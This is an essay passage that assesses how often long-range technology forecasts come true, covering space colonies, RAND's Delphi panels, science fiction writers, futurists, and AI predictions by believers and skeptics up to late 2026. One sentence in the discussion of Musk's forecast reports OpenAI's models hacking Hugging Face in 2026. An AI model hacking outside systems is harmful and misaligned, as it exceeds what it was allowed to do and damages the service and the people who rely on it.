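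Ćirković does better on the colonies. Becker argues that everyone at a Mars base would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that a settlement can start out dependent and later become self-sufficient, as children do. He imagines a Sumerian engineer who has seen only stone wheels and concludes that places without the right stone will always have to import wheels. The analogy is a fair warning against saying "never", but it gives no reason to believe his further claim that Martian colonists would almost certainly become independent eventually.

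Ćirković also objects that Becker discredits ideas by connecting them to billionaires, and points out that Becker wrote his book with a grant from a billionaire's foundation. Neither connection affects whether people can live on Mars. The two men mostly agree on the historical question. Like Becker, Ćirković treats space settlement as part of a broad transhumanist outlook, and he wants its supporters to join forces.

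The origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Anyone can check O'Neill's figure for the gravity in a spinning cylinder without knowing why he wanted to build one. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, such as a cost estimate that rests on hundreds of assumptions. Suppose a project has a 50 percent chance of being affordable. If neutral engineers endorse 80 percent of affordable projects and 20 percent of unaffordable ones as affordable, their endorsement should raise that chance to 80 percent. If promoters endorse 95 percent of affordable projects and 80 percent of unaffordable ones, their endorsement should raise it only to 54 percent. The promoters' endorsement adds little support, but it isn't evidence that the project will fail.

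Estimates for the space colonies became less favorable as they came from people with less at stake. O'Neill first put the cost at about $31 billion. The 1975 summer study, whose members were mostly sympathetic, put it at $100 billion. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against committing any money over the next ten years to developing solar power satellites, the colonies' main product. Opponents could have motives too. George Hazelrigg, who had analyzed the satellites in detail, told Michaud that they faced the combined power of the fusion lobby and the major energy companies.

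Promoters are more credible when they report something that hurts their case. For example, O'Neill's admission that slightly higher interest rates would wipe out the colonies' economic advantage is more credible than his claim that the advantage would be large.

Outsiders can test some claims about AI by rerunning a public benchmark or checking a proof by computer, and the results don't depend on what the developer hopes to earn. They can't check the evidence of faster research that Anthropic redacted, so they have to rely on METR's judgment, which is more reliable than the company's word but less reliable than the data would be.

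## How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Anyone can compare an old forecast with what happened, whatever the forecaster's motives, but the success rate they find depends on which forecasts they pick. Pinker's list of failed predictions, which includes domed cities and jet packs, doesn't show how often forecasts fail, because he could have compiled it whether forecasters were wrong 95 percent of the time or 5 percent.

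Forecasts that were too cautious would be just as easy to list, even for spaceflight. After Sputnik, Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in 1968 (it flew in 1961), a space station in 1980 (1971) and a Moon landing in about 2000 (1969). Look's scientists put the Moon trip in the 1990s. In 1958 even Stine didn't expect anyone in orbit until 1967.

The forecasters of 1958 did not foresee the spending on the race to the Moon, whereas von Braun assumed such spending when he gave 1981 as a date for Mars. Space experts therefore look far too optimistic to a skeptic who samples predictions from 1969, but too cautious to one who samples predictions from 1958.

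### Experts who expected too little

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Leo Szilard later recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942. His error was milder than it looks, because things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

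Companies have underestimated their own products too. In 1968 RCA, which then made computers, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 of them by 2000. By 1989 the country had about 45 million, roughly 200 times RCA's figure for 2000. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko also cites mobile phones, whose success surprised even some of their promoters. He still thinks technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic.

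Some predictions of disaster failed partly because farming improved faster than experts expected. The economist David Friedman recalls in Cato Unbound that in the 1960s almost every prominent figure thought population growth would keep much of the world poor. Paul Ehrlich predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Instead, extreme poverty fell steeply and people in poor countries ate more. Friedman concludes that on any major subject except the orbits of asteroids, a confident forecast a century ahead is worth almost nothing.

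Asimov described the space colony of 2026 for National Geographic. According to Big Issue, he also published a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

These cases are also hand-picked. They disprove the idea that experts always expect too much, but they can't show how often experts expect too little.

### Undersea cities, flying cars and meat from a dish

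Predictions of undersea colonies failed as clearly as predictions of space colonies. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler expected people to colonize the ocean long before 2000. According to Scientific American, Asimov wrote in 1964 that both underwater homes and cars that float on jets of air would be popular by 2014. Divers have stayed in small seafloor stations since 1962, usually for days or weeks, but nobody has settled there.

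Some predicted technologies were feasible, but too few people wanted them. *The Perils of Prediction* describes a 1950 vision of the year 2000 in which family helicopters are common and people eat food made from sawdust and shop by picture-phone. Only the shopping came close. US authorities certified Molt Taylor's flying car, the Aerocar, in 1956, and a manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that number. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay says much the same of automated grocery stores, which were feasible but unwanted.

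Domed cities were often proposals rather than forecasts. In 1960 Buckminster Fuller suggested putting a two-mile-wide dome over Manhattan. He was saying what New York could build, so counting his dome as a wrong forecast is a mistake, as it is with O'Neill's 1988 date.

Lab-grown meat, which was on Pinker's 2009 list, went on sale at a restaurant in Singapore in 2020 and at two American restaurants in 2023. In 2024 a Singapore butcher stocked a product that was 3 percent chicken cells and mostly plant protein. Lab-grown meat no longer belongs on the list, though a forecast that it would replace farm animals would still be wrong.

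### A hundred "very likely" innovations

To calculate a hit rate, someone has to choose a list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener provided such a list in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which names 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, meaning their average grade was 2 or better.

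Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers got the best grades. Human hibernation (listed twice, for hours and for months), mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defense got the worst. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent right. If those made up a fifth of the list, the rest would have been right only about 36 percent of the time. Kay similarly thought that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

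According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a chance of between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put everything on the first list above 83 percent, so they expected at least 83 of its forecasts to come true, and about 45 did. He concedes that they deny elsewhere in the book that they were trying to predict anything in particular, but a list headed "very likely" is hard to read as anything but a set of predictions.

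It is hard to judge whether 45 percent is a good score because nobody polled a comparison group of experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Some forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also so loosely worded that the judges could hardly agree on them.

### RAND's panels

A few years earlier, the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had grown out of the US Air Force, asked a larger group. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, read a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for dissent, and then answer again. This is meant to keep forceful speakers from swaying the rest. Eighty-two people, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants, took part in six panels and four rounds. For each development, the organizers worked out the year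 by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening, and reported the median.

The method is good at producing agreement. The science panel's median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 at first. Two rounds later, after the organizers had reworded the question and shared the panelists' reasons, it was 1983. Nobody had learned much about drugs in those few months, so the narrower range of answers is poor evidence that 1983 was a better forecast.

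The space panel considered 48 developments. It expected the first Moon landing to come eighth, a permanent Moon base for ten people twentieth and a landing on Mars twenty-fourth. Of these three, only the first has happened. The panel agreed most closely about the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. That timetable depended on the Apollo budget, so the panel's agreement was reliable only as long as the funding lasted.

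The automation panel did better. It expected shops to check credit through direct links to banks, libraries to find and copy documents automatically, and machines to translate between languages, and people now use all three every day. (It also expected automated communication to give rise to a universal language.)

RAND's own review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the correct forecasts and control of gravity among the incorrect ones. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so that forecast was easy to get right. The review gives no overall score, and it has the same weakness as a list of failures because readers can't tell how many correct and incorrect forecasts it left out.

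Its population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but the world reached that number in 2022, almost eighty years earlier. The panel made this error even though it had correctly identified people's willingness to use birth control as the most uncertain influence on growth, a factor that von Foerster's doomsday equation left out.

Years after another Delphi study, from 1969, researchers returned to its contributors. Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that the forecasts had been too optimistic and that many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

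### Three science fiction writers

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to test forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

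In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and had contractors score hundreds of predictions. It excluded their fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Predictions count as "difficult" if they went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
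|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition in preparation. Clarke was less careful in 1949, when he predicted that robots would be exploring all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein did badly, and some of his few correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but far from hopeless, and that today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust because people have put much more work into them.

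That verdict is a little too favorable. If the ambiguous cases and near misses count as failures, the combined hit rate falls from 44 percent to 37 percent. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in an average one for the same author. It also counted some very weak claims as correct, including one that was only a question about whether computers would make sports less interesting to watch.

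By Arb's scoring, the three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than at predicting how it would affect the economy and culture. Of their 216 clear-cut predictions about technical ability, 110 were right, or 51 percent. Of the other 173, 61 were right, or 35 percent.

### What a strict grader finds

Professional futurists score much lower under a stricter standard. One review of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists counted predictions as correct only if they had come true as written. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10 percent and O'Neill about zero. In his 1981 book *2081*, O'Neill wrote that many space colonies would exist by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year. Skeptics can fairly count that forecast against him because, unlike his 1974 schedule, it was not conditional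 on anyone deciding to pay.

These percentages depend on one person's grading, and the Kaku score covers only part of one book. A strict rule also marks forecasts as wrong when they are roughly right. In 1972 someone predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, up from about 327 in 1972. That forecast was still far more useful than most of the correct ones on the Arb list.

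A strong forecasting record can also mislead. The economist Bryan Caplan won the first 23 of his public bets to be settled, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That takes good judgment, but a forecaster using the same method would miss any dramatic change until it was nearly certain.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better studies and found serious limitations in all of them. Forecasters seldom say how confident they are, and hardly anyone records what a simple rule of thumb would have predicted. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. RAND's experts, for example, expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Two other studies that Karnofsky mentions found hit rates of 76 and 37 percent,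 but nobody can tell which group of forecasters was better without knowing how hard the questions were.

The overall hit rates are therefore too uncertain to settle whether forecasters in general deserve trust. The gap between fields is more reliable, because the same eight judges graded computing and everything else on the same scale, and only a very odd bias would produce a gap as large as the one Albright found. RAND's panels and Kay's recollections are consistent with this gap. Transport and space forecasts did well mainly in the years when a government was paying for a race.

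### Which class does the singularity belong to?

A skeptic who wants to apply a base rate to the singularity has to choose a reference class, and any forecast belongs to many classes. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is a forecast about computers. It is also an enthusiast's promise of a new way of life, like O'Neill's, and a claim that history is about to change as much as it did with industrialization. These classes have very different base rates, and statistics alone can't determine which one to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

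In space settlement, O'Neill's 30-year estimate, his forecast for 2010, the L5 Society's slogan about 1995 and Mars One's date of 2023 all failed. No successes in four forecasts would give a chance of zero, which is too strong a conclusion from so few cases. A traditional correction, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in six, or 17 percent. But if the class is spaceflight forecasts in general, it also includes Levitt's three, which all came true by his dates. The record is then three out of seven, and the corrected estimate is four in nine, or 44 percent.

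There are hardly any forecasts of transformations in human life to score, because almost nobody predicted industrialization before it began. Another approach is to estimate the chance of a transformation from how often they have happened. There have been two in roughly 12,000 years, farming and industry, which gives about a 0.3 percent chance of another in the 19 years to 2045. But counting by years gives a century with a few million people the same weight as one with billions. If inventions come from people, it makes more sense to count births. About 108 billion people have been born since farming began, and about 2.5 billion more will be born by 2045, which raises the estimate to 5 percent.

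| Reference class | Record | Starting estimate for 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement forecasts | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Those four plus Levitt's three | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Computing and communication forecasts for 2000 | about 80% right | 80% |
| Transformations, counted by years | 2 in 12,000 years | 0.3% |
| Transformations, counted by births | 2 in 108 billion births | 5% |

These estimates shouldn't be treated as serious probabilities, because the samples are tiny and three of the four settlement forecasts came from one circle of friends. But their range, from 0.3 to 80 percent, shows that a person can get nearly any answer by choosing the reference class after seeing the estimate each one gives.

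Averaging the classes doesn't solve the problem, because the weights need as much justification as the choice of class did. Someone who gives the settlement class three-quarters of the weight and computing one-quarter gets 33 percent, and someone who reverses the weights gets 64 percent.

The best reason to judge a new forecast by a group of past ones is that the same cause would affect both. If the space settlement forecasts failed because hardly anyone would pay for a colony, they are a good guide to other things hardly anyone would pay for, and a poor guide to the rest. The computing forecasts came true largely because customers kept buying each improvement, so they are a good guide to predictions that depend on customers continuing to do so. A skeptic who compares a singularity to space colonies therefore has to show that a lack of paying customers, or something similar, would also prevent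 a singularity, while a believer who compares it to computing has to show that it is the same kind of prediction as satellite television.

A class of forecasts is also more useful if there is evidence that belonging to it affects accuracy. Albright's results support sorting forecasts by field, and Arb's support separating forecasts of what machines can do from forecasts of how life will change. Nobody has shown that forecasts by people who like science fiction do worse than others on the same questions, so the only basis for putting the singularity in that class is its resemblance to the other forecasts there.

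Vinge's prediction of a greater-than-human machine is mostly about technical ability, so the record of computing forecasts has some bearing on it. Kurzweil's singularity requires both that machine and a transformation of human life. Multiplying Albright's 80 percent for the first part by 35 percent for the second, from Arb's scores on the economy and culture, gives a 28 percent chance of both. That is probably too high, because the forecasts behind both figures were mostly about much smaller changes. Kahn and Wiener, for example, did well in predicting that businesses would use computers but very badly in predicting that people would hibernate.

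## The record of forecasts about AI, by believers and by skeptics

Albright's judges gave forecasts about computers the best grades, but those forecasts were mostly about cheap communication and business machines rather than machines that think. Several founders of AI expected human-level machines within a few decades and were badly wrong. In the past two years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

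### The founders' dates

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He published the talk with Allen Newell the next year. The predictions about chess and theorems took about forty years to come true. A program settled the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

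Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources to study past AI forecasts. He quotes a history of the field, according to which early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, and that the rest would then follow fairly easily. The rest did not follow, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

Critics even more often quote Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". They usually date it to 1965, though Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He thinks it was less bold than it sounds, because Simon also expected people to keep many jobs, such as those in rough physical surroundings or those that involve dealing with customers face to face. But Simon's reason was comparative advantage, which means that people do the work they are relatively best at, and so would have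 jobs even if machines could do everything. His caution about employment therefore doesn't make his claim about machines' abilities less bold, and that claim was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong.

Marvin Minsky wrongly predicted in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but this quotation is probably unfair to him. Minsky denied saying it and later called it made up. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The earliest estimate Muehlhauser could find Minsky endorsing after that was from 1981, and its range of "four to 400 years" was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong.

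The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the Life quotation as a falsified forecast. Because the site accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open, it can't be used to calculate how often AI forecasts come true. It also quotes a 1988 forecast by Hans Moravec that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Moravec got his dates by projecting the growth of computing power until it reached his estimate of the brain's. According to the archive, he predicted the hardware correctly but was wrong about what it would do.

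Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for the intelligence explosion. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, from 1979 to 1994, and even his last range expired in 2004.

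Vinge did better. His thirty-year forecast failed in 2023, when no AI was more intelligent than people in any general sense, but he had also said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. His headline date was about three years too early if the Riemann proof meets his loose standard, and otherwise there are four years left until 2030.

### Were the optimists typical?

Muehlhauser thinks enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and was not universal even then. Most early AI papers give no dates for it, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would have adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. The first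 group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, but the third and largest group could still be right.

After the early 1970s, few experts talked about human-level AI as something for the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against overselling. A skeptic who describes seventy years of continuous promises is therefore exaggerating. Muehlhauser also sorted 65 published forecasts and found that 46 came from the founders, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, which makes them a poor sample of what AI researchers believed.

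### Kurzweil's scores

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about the year 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the predictions about 2009, and they judged about half right and half wrong. He repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, which he split into 105 statements, and his graders found more than half of them strongly wrong.

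Counting the 7 percent from the strict review of futurists, Kurzweil's scores range from terrible to excellent. The reviews graded different sets of predictions and used different standards. For example, only a generous grader would give credit for a product that exists but that few people use. Armstrong's two results are the most useful, because the same person organized both and neither came from Kurzweil. Half right at ten years is respectable, but the drop at twenty years is a reason to be wary of Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which he made forty years ahead, in 2005. His date of 2029 for AI that matches people at every task is three years away.

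### What AI had done by December 2026

Any assessment of the skeptics' forecasts needs to account for AI's progress in 2026, especially in mathematics. On May 20, OpenAI announced that its AI had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which an American institute offered a million-dollar prize in 2000.

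On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) explains that the company had given one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, so the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. The manuscripts cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one published list. OpenAI later withdrew three of them.

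One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent of a very large set of simple equations. The proof shows that finding an assignment that satisfies even 1 percent is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Another result is a new bound on the work needed to multiply large grids of numbers, an operation that accounts for much of the world's computing. Doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, but by less than 5 under the new bound, which grows as the width to the power 2.25. The new method is not yet practical.

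Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime, but OpenAI's model had proved that version six weeks earlier. The problem may have been within human reach too, since the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof with colleagues, which others are still checking.

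AI has also become good at forecasting. On September 5 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting current events, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Progress has been less dramatic outside areas like forecasting. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. As of October, AI had not greatly affected economic output or employment.

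### The skeptics' forecasts

The best early skeptic was probably the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI programs of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser, who had suspected that the report would be poor, read it and judged Dreyfus largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus did sometimes write that a digital computer could not do something when his argument applied only to the programming methods of the time. The difference matters a great deal because today's AI runs on digital computers but uses other methods. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, chose his words better. He gave a fair description of a neural network in 1961, when he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might take a machine in which no single component has an easily described job. He added that people might find such a machine very hard to invent.

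Cegłowski's assessment of AI held up less well. In the 2014 talk that compared computing with airliners, he said "the absolute state of the art in simulating intelligence" was a worm with 302 neurons. According to Idle Words, a supercomputer could make the simulated worm wiggle, though not with full fidelity, and nobody knew how to make it smarter. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 285 million times as many. Reaching that number takes 28 doublings, or 56 years at one every two years, so by this measure a skeptic in 2014 would have expected nothing like a human mind before 2070. But AI developers got their results without simulating brains neuron by neuron, so he had measured progress in an approach that hardly anyone used.

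In the same talk, Cegłowski mocks Musk's forecast that something seriously dangerous would happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year deadline passed in 2024. If the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in 2026 counts as seriously dangerous, Musk was off by about two years, a smaller error than Cegłowski's.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave more careful reasons in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He accepted that a singularity was compatible with the laws of physics and might happen. But his own field had taught him to set aside any question that depended on easier ones nobody could answer, and human-level AI seemed to depend on many of those. He also thought the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover it was the wrong goal. Forced to guess, he said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he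 allowed for surprises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that atomic energy and heavier-than-air flight had still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. This objection has held up well. Developers also did not need to answer most of the easier questions, since they trained large networks without first working out what intelligence is.

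Aaronson now reports the results with awe and fatigue. He titled an August 2026 post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, and in October he named OpenAI's release "The Mathocalypse". In November he described a proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, a year after his essay. The conjecture concerns a limit on how much quantum computers can speed up a certain class of yes-or-no problems. According to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), a startup obtained the proof with an internal version of Claude. Later that month, in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), he wrote that the week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity". He hoped it would stay confined to hard mathematics.

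Aaronson's old guess has not strictly failed, since no AI can yet do everything people do. But anyone who really expected the work to take centuries should have considered the events of 2026 nearly impossible, and his own reaction is good evidence that they don't fit his earlier view.

Other skeptics' claims looked wrong much sooner. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Navier-Stokes solution came the following month. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

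Marcus has a mixed record. In the summer of 2025 he listed about a dozen weaknesses of AI models, such as inventing facts and breaking the rules of chess, and said that expecting developers to solve all of them within two to three years "beggars belief". He reprints the list in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. That forecast is open until mid-2028, and he may well be right, because one unsolved weakness would be enough. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists in anything except menial work, a claim that would be very hard to defend now. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

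Rodney Brooks keeps the most disciplined record among the skeptics. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and he has graded them in public every January since. For many events, he predicted that they would happen no earlier than a certain year. For example, he does not expect a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a forecast looks right every year until the event happens, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. Brooks also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He has counted large language models as that event, which is generous because they are also deep neural networks.

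### Tournaments and surveys

Forecasting tournaments are a better test than quotations, since many people answer the same precise question before anyone knows the outcome. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He has a stake in the answer, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. The table gives some of the questions, with two about Millennium problems at the end.

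| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI can finish 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
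| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
| Solution of another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% chance (superforecasters) | The Riemann hypothesis, in November |

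As with Fermi's 10 percent for the chain reaction, the last row alone would mean little. The whole table is harder to explain away, because every error is in the same direction. But the seven errors are not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to slow down again. Todd admits that he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

He also blames the way people read test scores. Suppose a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in six months. From the same two scores, someone who assumes a gain of 2 points every six months expects 12 percent two years later, while someone who assumes continued doubling expects 64 percent.

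Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen months. Their error was modest compared with that of the founders, who predicted ten years for something that took forty.

But "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at another group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual 40.7 percent. That group expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. Its forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two other tests. Only its forecast for a hacking test was clearly too low,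 by 20 points. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI experts about 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their forecasts had been "just right" overall.

Open Philanthropy analyzed a prize tournament and found that forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most of the forecasters Todd considered were right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic output and jobs.

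*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is an unusually specific forecast. It describes AI that automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure that comes from the project's own update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The scenario was too slow on revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

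The scenario has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, they would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Kokotajlo's own median for a similar milestone is a little later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. His milestone is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The scenario followed the course its authors thought most likely, and a median can fall later than that because a project's possible delays are much longer than the time it could save by finishing early.

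These grades are good, but they cover the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly continues trends that were visible when it was written. The grades don't test its distinctive claim, that from 2027 AI will speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence within months.

Expert surveys of full human-level AI give later and less stable dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of even odds by about 2040 to 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a 2022 survey of AI researchers gave 2060 and a similar one in 2023 gave 2047, thirteen years earlier. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, their median answer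 was 2116, and nobody has a good explanation for the 69-year gap.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new estimates from experts and superforecasters of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

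### Opposite errors

Part of the explanation is that a forecast of a machine that can do everything comes true only when the last ability arrives, while a forecast about mathematics concerns only one ability. Suppose human-level AI requires 20 abilities, and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2035, independently of the others. The chance that all of them arrive by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Someone who bases a forecast on a typical ability will therefore give too early a date for the whole set.

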